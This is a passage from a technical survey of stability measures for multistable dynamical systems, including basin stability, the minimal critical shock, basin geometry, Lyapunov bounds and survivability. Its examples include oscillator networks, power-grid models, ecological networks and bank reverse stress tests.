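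To estimate basin stability, Menck and colleagues chose ten coupling strengths from each network's stable range. They drew starting states uniformly from a box in which every oscillator's first two variables lay between −15 and 15 and its third between −5 and 35. This box is large enough to contain the usual chaotic motion. Each run either reached synchrony or diverged to infinity. Among networks that could synchronise, the average share of runs that reached synchrony fell roughly exponentially as the wiring became more random. A smaller box and two other ways of generating networks gave the same pattern.

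The two rankings can be opposite because they measure different kinds of stability. The eigenvalue ratio determines how wide the range of coupling strengths is in which tiny deviations die out. A ratio further below the threshold of 37.85 does not imply that the network can recover from larger deviations. In these networks, shortcuts widened the range of workable coupling strengths but reduced the share of large displacements from which the network recovered.

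Random networks stay synchronous at weaker couplings than nearly regular ones, so their stable range, and therefore their average, includes weaker couplings. Some of the decline could come from this difference in coupling strength instead of wiring.

Menck and colleagues conjecture that small-world wiring is a compromise between the two kinds of stability. On the same map as their simulated networks, they place eight real ones, including the cortex of the cat and the macaque, the nervous system of a roundworm and four power grids. All eight fall in the small-world region. This agrees with the conjecture but does not test it, because short links also take fewer resources to build and maintain, which would favour regular wiring even if stability played no part. The calculations also use Rössler oscillators rather than models of neurons or generators.

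### Shocking one node at a time

In that study, each shock displaced all 100 oscillators at once. Real disturbances often start in one place, such as a short circuit at a single power station. To estimate single-node basin stability, the analyst draws random states for only one node, leaves all the others on the attractor, and counts how often the whole network returns to it.

Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, illustrate basin stability with two coupled oscillators that each rest at the value 2. A shock can move the first oscillator anywhere between 0 and 4, and the pair recovers if the first lands between 1 and 3, so its basin stability is 1/2. If the attractor is a cycle or chaotic motion, the result can depend on where along it the shock strikes, so they apply shocks at several points and average the results.

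Menck and three co-authors used the single-node version in 2014 to look for weak points in power grids. The usual simplified model treats every node as a rotating machine, either a generator or a consumer. Its phase θ*i*, measured relative to the grid's normal rotation, obeys

d²θ*i*/d*t*² = *P**i* − α dθ*i*/d*t* + *K* Σ sin(θ*j* − θ*i*)

where *P**i* is the power that the node feeds in (negative for a consumer), α is the damping, *K* is the capacity of the lines, and the sum runs over the nodes *j* linked to *i*. In normal operation the phases stay constant relative to one another. After a bad enough shock, one or more machines turn at a different frequency and do not return.

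*Network susceptibilities* (Manik, Rohden and colleagues, 2016) reports that extensive simulations in the 2014 study showed particularly low basin stability at nodes next to a dead end, which is a node with only one line to the rest of the grid. It explains this result with an example on the British grid's layout. A brief increase in power at a node *s*, whose neighbour *t* is a dead end, strongly affects both nodes but has little effect on the rest of the grid, which soon pulls *s* back into step. Node *t* has no other line to pull it back, so it loses synchrony permanently.

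Space Daily's *Connecting dead ends increases power grid stability* adds that a case study of the Scandinavian grid confirmed the result, and that connecting the dead ends to a second node made the simulated grids more stable. In a press release from PIK, the Potsdam institute where the authors worked, co-author Hans Joachim Schellnhuber said a few extra lines would "definitely be affordable" compared with a blackout.

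### Do dead ends matter in realistic grids?

Later studies found the pattern in some models but not in others. Mitra and colleagues applied 1,000 shocks to each node in a model of the British grid with 120 nodes and 165 lines. Basin stability fell into three groups (below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.75, and above 0.75), and dead ends had the lowest values. They say this agrees with the 2014 study, although the weak points in that study were the neighbours of dead ends. Their model uses the same equation, with identical line capacities and machines that differ only in whether they supply or consume power, so it is not an independent check of the physics.

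Wolff, Lind and Maass (2018), in *Power grid stability under perturbation of single nodes*, compared a 73-node test grid that has realistic differences between lines and machines with a homogenised version, in which all lines are alike and all generators supply equal power. They simulated each version with and without internal nodes, which represent the electrical distance between a generator and the point where it joins the grid. Including these nodes greatly changes the equations, because every machine is then coupled directly to every other.

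The shocks covered all possible phases but changed the frequency by at most 1 hertz, about the largest deviation in the European blackout of 2006. The homogenised grid recovered from every shock. The realistic grid sometimes failed, but each node's failure probability was at most 30 percent without internal nodes and at most 20 percent with them.

The dead-end pattern appeared only in the realistic grid without internal nodes, where the neighbours of dead ends had the highest failure probabilities, followed closely by the dead ends. When Wolff and colleagues included internal nodes, the most dangerous nodes were those that generated or consumed the most power. Almost none of the nodes that could bring down this version of the grid could bring down the version without internal nodes.

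The results differ from those of the 2014 study partly because the shocks differ in size. Wolff and colleagues report that the earlier study analysed the equivalent of their homogenised grid without internal nodes, but with frequency shocks about 100 times larger. In their own grid, this type of model has no weak nodes for shocks of up to 1 hertz. The dead-end effect may therefore be a real property of the equations that matters mainly for shocks much larger than any a grid experiences. This evidence comes from one test grid, and another with lines closer to their capacity might fail after smaller shocks.

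Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, tested grids in which electronic inverters replace the rotating machines and the loads draw a fixed amount of power. With such loads, voltages and currents must satisfy the laws of circuits at every moment, so most randomly drawn states are physically impossible. To generate possible states, they start from normal operation and push the system in the direction of one node's variables for a random time of up to a second, keeping only the part of the push that the constraints allow. A stronger push makes the test more informative but also spreads to other nodes, so the strength has to be a compromise.

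They applied the method to 100 artificial grids of 100 nodes each. A node's number of links predicted its stability better than the classes of network position that had worked in earlier models. This shows that findings about a grid's layout may not carry over when the machines attached to the grid change. It does not rule out a role for dead ends, which by definition have one link.

### Choosing the region

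The grid studies show that much can depend on the box from which shocks are sampled, though this choice often receives little justification. Menck and colleagues chose theirs partly for statistical convenience. They recommend a region in which basin stability is typically above 1/6, because the standard error from 500 runs is then less than a tenth of the estimate. This is reasonable for ranking networks, and they checked that another box gave the same ranking, but the estimate is not the probability that a real network will survive its next disturbance.

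They acknowledge that basin stability, when computed with a uniform distribution over a box, is a property of the system alone and contains no information about the disturbances the system will actually face. They suggest combining it with a non-uniform distribution of shocks. For a power grid, one could build such a distribution from records of past faults, but the largest shocks, which matter most, are the rarest in any record.

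### Several nodes at once

Mitra and colleagues extended the method to shocks that hit *m* nodes at once. For each *m*, they pick many random sets of *m* nodes, give the nodes in each set independent random states, count how often the system returns, and average over the sets. They then look for the critical number of nodes, the smallest *m* at which the average falls below a chosen threshold.

The first example is a network of 81 Rössler oscillators with a few highly connected hubs. The average is close to 1.018 exp(−0.037*m*), so each additional shocked node reduces the average chance of return by about 3.6 percent. The critical number is 60 nodes for a threshold of 0.1. In the British grid, the average falls steeply up to about 12 nodes, then slowly, and levels off near 0.0005 beyond about 80 nodes. The grid's critical number is 70 for a threshold of 0.001.

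If 21 oscillators are protected and a shock strikes the other 60, the network returns only about 10 percent of the time. If 50 grid nodes are protected and a shock strikes the rest, the grid returns about 0.1 percent of the time. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that protecting those nodes would keep the network working. A safety margin needs a much higher threshold for the chance of return. On the fitted curve for the oscillators, that chance is already below 90 percent when four nodes are hit and below half when 20 are.

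An average over random sets can also conceal which nodes matter. Rungta, Meena and Sinha (2018) examined this in *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness*. Their nodes each have two stable states, −1 and +1, and follow

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *C*(*m* − *x*)

where *m* is now the average state of the node's neighbours and *C* is the coupling strength. All the nodes start near the same stable state, and a shock throws some of them towards the other.

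In a star of 100 nodes, where one hub connects to 99 others, a shock to the hub alone can move the entire network into the other state. If the shocks spare the hub, the network almost always recovers, even when they hit up to about 70 percent of the outer nodes. Each outer node has the hub as its only neighbour and follows it closely, while the hub responds to the average of its 99 neighbours, so any one of them barely changes it. This asymmetry arises because the equation averages influences. If it added them up instead, the full influence of every neighbour would act on the hub.

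The position of the shocked nodes matters even when all nodes are equivalent. Rungta and colleagues found that a ring of 100 such nodes never recovered from a shock to eight adjacent nodes at any coupling they tried, but could recover if the eight were scattered. A scattered node has unshocked neighbours on both sides to pull it back, which a node inside a cluster lacks because its neighbours are in the same wrong state.

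Rungta and colleagues found that in less extreme networks with hubs, the best guide to a node's importance was how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. Mitra and colleagues found only weak correlations with this measure, −0.21 among their oscillators and 0.28 in the British grid. So no general rule identifies the critical nodes from a map of the network alone. The analyst has to simulate shocks to the sets of nodes that an accident or an attacker is likely to hit.

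### Fractal and riddled basins

The procedure assumes that each simulated run ends at the correct attractor. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and near a basin boundary a tiny rounding error can send a run to the wrong attractor. Schultz and colleagues tested how much these errors matter when boundaries are extremely intricate.

Suppose each state in the simulation is known only to within an error ε. The outcome is then uncertain for states within ε of a basin boundary. If the boundary is a smooth curve, the uncertain fraction of states is proportional to ε, so making the error ten times smaller also makes the uncertain fraction ten times smaller. If the boundary is fractal, with new detail at every magnification, the fraction is proportional to ε^α, where α can be well below 1. With α = 0.2, for example, halving the uncertain fraction requires making the error 32 times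 smaller.

Their fractal example is a damped pendulum with a periodic driving force. It has four main attractors, two in which it rotates and two in which it swings back and forth, and in some regions starting states that lead to different attractors are finely mixed. They simulated 50 fixed starting states at different precisions, up to 16 significant digits, and some states reached a different attractor when the precision changed. But when they estimated basin stability from 1,000 random states, precision had no systematic effect, and most estimates were within one standard error of the most precise one. This is likely because rounding changes the outcome of only a minority of runs, moving some into each basin and others out, so the errors largely cancel.

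Basin stability is harder to estimate when a basin is riddled, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, also contains a substantial share of points that lead elsewhere. Even a tiny shock can then move the system out of the basin. Schultz and colleagues used a mathematical map with three attractors whose basins riddle one another. When they varied the precision, the basin stability estimates differed from the most precise value by up to 50 percent, in no consistent direction. More runs do not help, because they reduce only the sampling error. The estimates became fairly steady only in a small region close to one of the attractors, where nearly all the states belong to its basin.

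If the shape of the basins is unknown, Schultz and colleagues suggest estimating basin stability at high and low numerical precision, for instance with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, and comparing the difference with the standard error. If the difference is smaller, rounding has no significant effect. Riddled basins also occur outside mathematics, and Schultz and colleagues cite an experiment with laser-cooled ions that indicates one. No experimenter could set the starting state of such a system precisely enough to predict the outcome, so the difficulty is physical as well as numerical.

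### Basin stability near a collapse

Even a reliable estimate of basin stability may not warn of a collapse. In the previous section's two models from Morr and colleagues, basin stability falls to zero gradually for the ocean current but abruptly for the predators and prey. Morr and colleagues used 100,000 starting states at each step, so the sampling error is at most 0.0016, too small to explain the difference.

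The cause is how each attractor disappears. In the ocean model, an unstable cycle forms on the edge of the basin when the flow of fresh water reaches about 0.36 in the model's units. The cycle shrinks as the flow increases and meets the attractor at about 0.39. The basin then has no volume left, so basin stability must reach zero.

The predator-prey cycle, by contrast, touches the boundary of its basin at only one point, and the basin is still large around the rest of the cycle. A uniform distribution over the whole range of populations gives little weight to states near that point, so the estimate barely changes as the cycle approaches the boundary.

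Basin stability would decline before the collapse if the sampled shocks were instead small displacements from the cycle itself. More of these shocks become fatal as the cycle nears the boundary, especially those that strike when the populations are most exposed. The choice of shock distribution therefore affects both the value of basin stability and whether it works as a warning.

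## The smallest shock that causes a transition

A basin stability estimate requires a shock distribution, which may be unknown. The minimal critical shock requires no probabilities. It is the smallest shock that moves a system out of its basin, so the system recovers from every smaller shock, whatever its direction. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, call it the stability threshold and compare it to the highest bullet energy that a bulletproof vest is guaranteed to stop. They define it as the shortest distance between the attractor *A* and the boundary of its basin:

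σ = inf {dist(*a*, *b*): *a* in *A*, *b* on the basin boundary}

For the drier forest in the earlier sections, σ is 35 percentage points of cover. In a system with more than one variable, the search for σ also finds the direction in which the smallest shock causes a transition. A shock somewhat larger than σ causes a transition only if it is in roughly that direction. If the attractor is a cycle, the shock must also occur while the system is near the part of the cycle closest to the basin boundary.

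### The unit of distance

The minimal critical shock depends on how one measures the size of a shock that changes several variables at once. Take two hypothetical systems, each with 100 variables that rest at 0 and can rise to at most 1. System A fails if any variable reaches 0.9, and system B fails if their sum reaches 20.

| Unit of shock size | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any variable | 0.9 | 0.2 |
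| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 0.9 | 2 |
| Sum of all the changes | 0.9 | 20 |
| Number of variables changed | 1 | 20 |

System A is more robust than the other system by the first unit but less robust by the other three. The right unit depends on what causes the shocks. If one event, such as a heatwave, shifts every variable together, the largest single change is a sensible unit. If a separate accident causes each change, counting the changed variables makes more sense. The critical number of nodes that Mitra and colleagues calculated is also a count, but it is based on an average over random sets, so the smallest set that can cause a transition may be much smaller.

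Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, call the choice of unit an interpretative decision as well as a technical one. They use Euclidean distance. Each node in their power-grid model has a phase and a frequency, which have different units, so they allow shocks to only one of the two. They chose frequency because fluctuations in supply and demand affect it first.

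### Searching for the nearest boundary

The basin boundary rarely has a formula, but an analyst can simulate any given state and see whether the system returns to the attractor. Klinshov and colleagues start near the attractor and move outward until a run fails to return. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the last state that returned and the first that did not, which locates a point on the boundary. There they approximate the boundary by a plane, find the point on the plane closest to the attractor, and take a step along the boundary towards it. They repeat this until they reach a point where any small move along the boundary increases the distance from the attractor.

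Such a point is only a local minimum, so they repeat the search from different starts and keep the shortest distance. To find σ for many values of a parameter, they start each search from the previous answer. This cut the computing time about fivefold for a pendulum at 16 values of the driving force. In a network, they begin with the nodes uncoupled, where the thresholds are easy to find, and follow the thresholds as the coupling increases.

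Halekotte and Feudel search for the smallest fatal shock without locating the basin boundary. They draw random shocks from a ball around the attractor and shrink the ball each time they find a fatal one. They then take the smallest fatal shock found this way, hold its size fixed, and adjust its direction to make the deviation from the attractor as large as possible after a set time. They reduce the size slightly and adjust the direction again, until no direction they find is fatal. This works because a state just outside the basin first moves along the boundary towards a saddle, an equilibrium like a mountain pass, and stays near it for a while. A state further outside leaves sooner, so the growth of the deviation roughly measures how far outside the basin the state lies. The idea comes from fluid dynamics, where researchers look for the smallest disturbance that makes a smooth flow turbulent.

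Either search can miss a smaller fatal shock elsewhere, so its result is an upper bound on the minimal critical shock. Klinshov and colleagues estimate that the probability of having missed a closer point falls exponentially with the number of random restarts. Their estimate assumes that the boundary has a similar curvature near the point found and the closer one. A thin spike of the neighbouring basin could come much closer to the attractor and still occupy so few directions that the restarts would miss it.

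The tangent plane also requires a smooth boundary, and many boundaries are not smooth. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several attractors, includes a driven pendulum whose three basins share one fractal boundary. Klinshov and colleagues suggest taking random steps along such a boundary and keeping those that reduce the distance, but they had not tested when this converges. Halekotte and Feudel found fractal structure in their power grid, where they stop shrinking the shock only after several failures in a row. The minimal critical shock is zero for the riddled basins of the previous section.

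### Weak points in pendulums and networks

Klinshov and colleagues' pendulum has friction α and a constant driving force *P*:

dθ/d*t* = ω, dω/d*t* = −αω + *P* − sin θ

A driven pendulum can hang at rest or rotate indefinitely, much as a generator can run in step with the grid or lose synchrony. When *P* is below about 0.15, the smallest shock that sets the pendulum rotating is a push in the direction of the driving force. Above 0.15, it is a push in the opposite direction. Basin stability was lower for pushes along the driving force at every value of *P*. The two results are compatible, because above 0.15 a smaller push can set the pendulum rotating if it is backward, even though a larger share of forward pushes do so. The paper nevertheless treats the difference as a failure of basin stability to detect the more dangerous direction. The crossover value is somewhat arbitrary because the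 measure of shock size combines an angle with a speed, so a different unit of time could change it.

The network example has up to 100 nodes. An uncoupled node follows *x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*) + *x*(*t*)², with *a* between 0 and 1. It returns to 0 from any state between −1 and 1 − *a*, so a smaller push can prevent its return if the push is upward. Coupling makes upward pushes less dangerous because the unshocked neighbours pull the node back down. But it makes downward pushes more dangerous, because a node pushed to −1 would jump to 1 − *a* at the next step without coupling, and the pull of its neighbours carries it past that threshold. The upward and downward thresholds cross when a node's total coupling is about 0.6, and they crossed in all five kinds of network tested. The overshoot depends on discrete time steps, so strong coupling may not make downward pushes more dangerous in continuous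 systems.

Halekotte and Feudel searched for the smallest fatal shock in 59 plant-pollinator networks, with links taken from field data. In their model, no species can persist without its partners, the benefit from partners levels off, and plants compete with plants and pollinators with pollinators. All species have the same parameters, so they differ only in their position in the network. In a network from Morant Point in Jamaica, ten species form a branch that a single link joins to a well-connected core. The smallest fatal shock reduces those ten and the core species they attach to, and slightly increases every other species, which adds to the competition on the branch. All ten then die out, while most of the core species become more abundant than before the shock.

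In other networks, many specialists depend on one generalist, and the shock falls mostly on that generalist. These networks are more robust if the generalist also has many links to the core. A shock counts as fatal here if the network loses even one species, so the measure reflects the network's weakest branch. Collapsing the core could take a much larger shock.

They also tested the 120-node British grid, using the simplified equation from the previous section. They analysed one random arrangement of equal numbers of generators and consumers. The smallest shock that causes a transition overloads the single line joining the seven northernmost nodes to the rest. Five of the seven are consumers, so this line already carries a heavy load. The shock slows those seven machines and speeds up others further away. The difference in speed then creates a difference in phase that the line cannot correct.

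The search also found four other local minima, each with a different critical line. All five minima involve a part of the grid with a local surplus of generators or consumers, and in four of them a single line connects that part to the rest. One of these parts is a dead end attached to a node with six links. This supports the earlier findings about dead ends, but only within the same family of simplified models, and does not show whether dead ends matter in the more detailed grid that Wolff and colleagues tested.

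### Why random shocks overestimate it

An obvious shortcut is to apply random shocks of increasing size and record the smallest that is fatal. With many variables this gives far too large an answer, as a calculation by Klinshov and colleagues explains. All the shocks of size *q* form a sphere around the attractor. If *q* is slightly larger than σ, a small cap of the sphere pokes through the basin boundary. The width of the cap is proportional to √(*q* − σ), and with *N* variables its area is proportional to the width raised to the power *N* − 1. The fatal share of random shocks of size *q* is therefore

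1 − *S* ∝ (*q* − σ)^((*N* − 1)/2)

With 3 variables, halving the excess *q* − σ halves the share of shocks that cause a transition. With 21 variables, it divides that share by 1,024, and with 101 variables, by about 10^15. Someone who samples shocks just above the threshold will see no transitions and may conclude that the threshold is much further away.

Basin stability can fall while the minimal critical shock stays the same. Suppose a system has *n* variables that rest at 0, and it fails if any of them exceeds 0.9. The minimal critical shock is 0.9 for every *n*, because moving one variable by that amount is always the shortest way out. If a shock sets each variable independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, each stays at or below 0.9 with probability 0.95, so basin stability is 0.95^*n*. That is 95 percent for *n* = 1, 60 percent for *n* = 10 and about 0.6 percent for *n* = 100. Basin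 stability falls because the shock displaces all the variables at once, and the system fails if any one of them crosses the boundary.

Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the minimum of 0.9. With *n* = 100, a random direction spreads the shock over all the variables, and a typical shock must reach a Euclidean length of about 3.7 before any variable exceeds 0.9. Even among a million random directions, the shortest fatal shock has a length of about 1.7. If all shocks have length 1, only about one in 10^35 is fatal, so no feasible sample would contain a failure. An attacker who knew the system could cause a failure with a shock of this length by pushing a single variable.

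Basin stability is the more useful measure if shocks are accidental and their distribution is known. The minimal critical shock is more useful if someone may choose the shock deliberately, or if a single failure is unacceptable.

### Basins with tentacles

The distance to the nearest boundary can be misleading because it does not determine where most of a basin lies. A dispute about rings of *n* oscillators showed this. Each oscillator responds to its two nearest neighbours through the sine of the phase difference. The attractors are the twisted states described earlier, in which the phase makes *q* whole turns around the ring, and they are stable if |*q*| is below *n*/4. In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan started the ring from random phases and found that basin size fell with the number of turns as exp(−*kq*²).

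Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod (2017), in *The size of the sync basin revisited*, objected that random starting points could not cover so large a space. For 83 oscillators, even a coarse grid with a spacing of 0.5 radians has about 10^91 points, so they measured the basins locally. They calculated that, for positive *q*, the distance to the nearest saddle on the boundary is proportional to 1 − 4*q*/*n*. If the basin is roughly a hypercube of that half-width, its volume is proportional to (1 − 4*q*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−4*q*) for large *n*. In tests along 1,000 random directions, the exit distance also fell roughly linearly with *q*. It was longer than the formula predicts, which they attributed to random pushes not pointing along the shortest way out.

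*Basins with Tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) repeated both measurements on 83 oscillators. Estimating the share of runs that reach an attractor does not require covering the space, so the objection about coverage did not matter for the larger basins. The shares for states with fewer than seven turns had settled by a million runs, and they followed the exp(−*kq*²) law. The objection does hold for small basins, because even 10 million runs reached no state with more than eight turns. Random starts therefore provide no direct evidence about those states.

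Zhang and Strogatz then pushed the system away from each twisted state in random directions until it first left the basin. Almost all the random starting points that had led to that state were further from it than these exit points. Hypercubes built from the exit distances would together fill at most 10^−34 of the state space. The local method had measured only a small region around each attractor and missed nearly all of the basin.

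Zhang and Strogatz describe the basin as an octopus. Its head is the compact region around the attractor, and its tentacles are long, thin extensions that wind between those of other basins. A line drawn outward from the attractor can leave the basin and enter it again further out, so a shock can cause a transition even when a larger one in the same direction does not. When they shifted every phase by a random amount, the probability of return stopped falling once the maximum shift reached 0.8π, and stayed roughly constant above zero. Recovery is guaranteed only for shocks smaller than the minimal critical shock, but it may still be common for much larger ones.

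They expect such basins to be common in systems with many variables and few attractors. If every basin fitted inside a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling a space of 83 dimensions would take at least 2^83, or about 10^25, basins. The ring has only 41 stable twisted states, so at least some basins must stretch further. They could do so through tentacles, but a basin could also be a single broad region spanning the whole space.

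Volume far from the attractor is not enough to establish that basins in other systems have tentacles. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, studied packings of 32 soft spheres. In disordered packings, most of a basin's volume lay at distances where only about one point in 10^30 belonged to the basin. This resembles thin tentacles, but they found a similar profile for a 93-dimensional hypercube measured from one of its corners. A straight line that leaves the basin and then re-enters it is better evidence, because this cannot happen with a convex shape such as a hypercube.

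### A proof for rings of oscillators

All this evidence came from simulations until April 2026, when Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proved versions of these results for a related ring. Sine coupling weakens once two neighbours are more than a quarter-turn apart, but Groisman's coupling keeps growing until they are half a turn apart. This keeps the number of turns constant for almost every starting state. The final attractor is then known from the starting phases alone, so finding the sizes and shapes of the basins becomes a problem about random numbers.

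The proof also shows that the minimal critical shock from full synchrony has a Euclidean length of π/√2, about 2.2, for any number of oscillators. This shock pushes two neighbours a quarter-turn each in opposite directions, which leaves them half a turn apart. Along a typical random direction, the system first leaves the basin at a distance of about (π/2)√(*n*/ln *n*) when *n* is large. This distance is roughly 7 for 100 oscillators and 52 for 10,000, so random sampling overestimates the minimal critical shock more as the number of oscillators grows.

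Almost all of the basin lies further out still, about 1.81√*n* from the attractor. A straight path from synchrony to a random state crosses about *n*/4 basin boundaries. Groisman also proves that an endless line passes through every basin repeatedly, but points out that this is weaker evidence of an unusual shape. Phases wrap around, so an endless line would do the same for almost any division of the space.

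Basin size in this model is proportional to exp(−6*q*²/*n*). This confirms the form of the law that Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan found, but not its width for the sine ring. For 83 oscillators, Groisman's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.63 turns. Delabays and colleagues measured 2.63 for the random starting states of the sine ring and 1.63 for the attractors those states reached. The spread narrows because sine coupling lets the number of turns change as the ring settles. No one has proved that the results about shape also hold for sine coupling.

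### Compact basins

Some attractors in systems with many variables have basins without tentacles. *Rare but stable* (Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti, 2026) studies swarmalators, which are oscillators that also move. Each has a phase and a position on a ring, and interacts with all the others. The model has many twisted and clustered equilibria besides the states already known. A million random starts at each system size reached none of these equilibria, yet they survive small random kicks to every variable. The largest kick they tolerate is proportional to 1/*q* for states with a large number *q* of twists, and to 1/*m* for states with *m* clusters.

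Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues then increased the kicks to the scale of random starting states. The probability of return fell to zero in the swarmalator model, although some runs in an ordinary ring of oscillators still returned from that far away. The region from which the swarmalator model returns to each state therefore does not extend beyond its core. The researchers attribute the difference to the coupling, because neighbours in a ring can rearrange locally and bring a distant state back, while every unit in the swarmalator model responds to an average over all the others.

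This evidence is numerical, and most of these states are neutrally stable rather than strictly attractors, so after a small kick the system stays nearby but does not fully return. Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues count a state as surviving if its pattern remains at least about 90 percent intact. The result is compatible with Zhang and Strogatz's counting argument, which shows only that the basins cannot all be small boxes, because here the basins of other states take up practically the whole space. The result does refute the assumption that a stable state's basin must have tentacles because the system has many variables.

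### Guaranteed lower bounds

A search gives an upper bound on the minimal critical shock, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. The classical way to get one is to use a Lyapunov function, which generalises energy. This is a function *V* of the state that is lowest at the attractor and decreases along every path in some surrounding region. If all the states with *V* below some value *c* form a closed-off pocket inside that region, no path can leave the pocket, and every path in it leads to the attractor. The pocket therefore lies inside the basin, so the distance from the attractor to the pocket's edge is a lower bound on σ.

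The pendulum's mechanical energy, *V* = ω²/2 − cos θ − *P*θ, can be used to find a safe shock size. Along a path, d*V*/d*t* = −αω², so *V* decreases whenever the pendulum moves. The escape route that takes the least energy passes over the saddle at θ = π − arcsin *P*. With *P* = 0.1, the saddle is 1.70 units of energy above the attractor, so a push must give the pendulum a speed of √(2 × 1.70) = 1.84 to reach it. Every shock with a Euclidean length below 1.84 is therefore safe, which can be established without simulation.

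With friction of 0.04, the value Klinshov and colleagues use, the true σ is about 1.9, only slightly above the guaranteed 1.84. But *V* does not include friction, so the guarantee stays at 1.84 however strong the friction is. When friction exceeds about 0.08, the rotating state no longer exists and the pendulum comes to rest after any push, so the bound is still correct but extremely conservative. In general, a Lyapunov bound certifies only a region of one particular shape, and that region must stop at the first place where the proof fails, even if the basin continues in every other direction.

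The gap can be enormous in a large system. With Groisman's coupling, the proof covers every state in which all neighbours are less than half a turn apart, which is almost every state. For sine coupling, the same argument works only if all neighbours are less than a quarter turn apart. Fewer than one in 10^24 random states of 83 oscillators meet this condition, although nearly all random states settle into some twisted state.

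The main difficulty is finding *V*. Klinshov and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because there is often no constructive way to find it. Energy can serve as *V* in systems where it only decreases over time, but many systems are not like this. In the swarmalator model, the natural energy is a Lyapunov function when both couplings have the same sign, but not when their signs are opposite. In the latter case, Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues had to use simulations to establish where most starting states lead.

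If the equations are polynomials, software can search for a polynomial *V* by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, but the problem grows quickly. For 100 variables with cubic equations and a *V* of degree four, the standard method needs a matrix with 176,851 rows. Analysts can shrink the problem by using the structure of a network, or by choosing a simpler *V* and accepting a smaller pocket.

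### Reverse stress tests

Banks carry out a similar search. In an ordinary stress test, the bank or its regulator chooses a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates the losses. A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for the scenarios that would cause it. British regulators began to require reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because banks had tended to choose scenarios they could survive.

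In the simplest mathematical version, losses are proportional to changes in a few risk factors. Suppose a bank with 10 billion pounds of capital loses 3 billion for each standard deviation fall in house prices and 4 billion for each standard deviation rise in interest rates. If only one factor moved, the bank would fail after a fall in house prices of 3.3 standard deviations or a rise in interest rates of 2.5. If the two factors are independent, the smallest shock that causes failure combines a fall in house prices of 1.2 standard deviations with a rise in interest rates of 1.6, at a distance of 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2 standard deviations. Testing one factor at a time would therefore overestimate the margin as 2.5 standard deviations.

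If the factors follow a normal distribution, measuring distance in standard deviations makes the nearest failure the most plausible one. When the boundary is also flat, as it is here, the distance to the nearest failure determines the probability of failure for any number of risk factors. This probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds that distance, which is 2.3 percent for a distance of 2. If adverse moves in the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, the distance shrinks to 1.64 and the probability rises to 5 percent. The relation does not hold for a curved boundary or one with many faces, as in the example with 100 variables.

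Real bank failures seldom have such a simple boundary. Depositors and lenders may withdraw their money well before the capital is gone, and forced sales can lower the value of what the bank still holds. Many reverse stress tests therefore rely on experts who work backwards from a failure to events that could cause it. These experts can overlook a smaller shock that they didn't consider, just as a computer search can stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one.

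## Slow recovery, repeated shocks and continuous noise

Basin stability and the minimal critical shock both assume a single shock, followed by as much time as the system needs to recover. A system can score well on both and still spend a century in a ruined state before recovering. It may also suffer a second shock while recovering from the first, and smaller disturbances such as weather never stop.

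### Damage on the way back

*Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) defines survivability as the probability that a shocked system stays inside a chosen region of acceptable states from the shock until time *t*. The estimate works like that of basin stability and has the same standard error. It can take less computation, because a simulation can stop as soon as the system leaves the region, and one batch of runs gives the survivability for every *t* up to the end of the simulation.

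The two-variable linear example from the section on return speed has a basin stability of 1, but a shock of one unit to *y*₂ first drives *y*₁ up to 2.5. Suppose irreparable damage occurs if *y*₁ goes above 2 or below −2, and shocks to *y*₂ are uniform between −1 and 1. Every shock larger than 0.8 in magnitude does damage, so survivability is 0.8. If *y*₂ did not drive *y*₁, survivability would be 1 with the same eigenvalues. Hellmann and colleagues derive general bounds on survivability for linear systems. These bounds depend strongly on the eigenvectors (the directions along which deviations decay), not just on the eigenvalues.

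Hellmann and colleagues also apply survivability to a simple model of the Earth's carbon, which moves between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. People remove carbon from the land at a rate α. When α is low, the only attractor is a state with plenty of vegetation, so basin stability is 1. But from some starting states, the land becomes in effect a global desert, with almost no carbon for a long period before the vegetation recovers. They count a run as a failure if the land ever holds less than a tenth of all the carbon, because civilisation would have collapsed by then and the later recovery in the model would not matter.

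As α rises towards about 0.35, survivability falls almost steadily while basin stability stays at 1. A second attractor then appears, and basin stability drops abruptly. Survivability hardly changes at that point, presumably because most of the runs that now end in the desert were already passing through it.

### Deadlines and other conditions

Finite-time basin stability is the probability that a system returns to within a stated distance of its attractor by a time *T*, so it also excludes recoveries that take too long. In the forest model with its threshold at 0.3, basin stability is 0.70 if a shock is equally likely to leave any cover from 0 to 100 percent. If the forest must return to within 5 percentage points of its usual 80 percent cover in 3 time units, it has to start from at least 46 percent, so the probability falls to 0.54.

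*Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) generalises this idea by counting a run only if it returns to the attractor and meets a stated condition on the way. The condition might forbid certain states, limit the speed of change or cap the total damage. Survivability, by contrast, does not require the system to end at any particular attractor.

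In the same carbon model, van Kan and colleagues simulated 500 sudden losses of vegetation, such as immense wildfires might cause, at each value of α. The share of runs that recovered within 90 time units fell smoothly from 1 at α = 0.02 to 0 at about 0.31, while basin stability stayed at 1 until α reached about 0.4.

Their other example is the Lorenz equations, a simple model of a fluid that is heated from below and can settle into rotating in either direction. At a critical level of heating, a third, chaotic attractor appears and abruptly takes over much of the two basins. Basin stability gave almost no warning of this. But the share of runs that settled without ever reversing direction fell steadily, starting well before the critical level.

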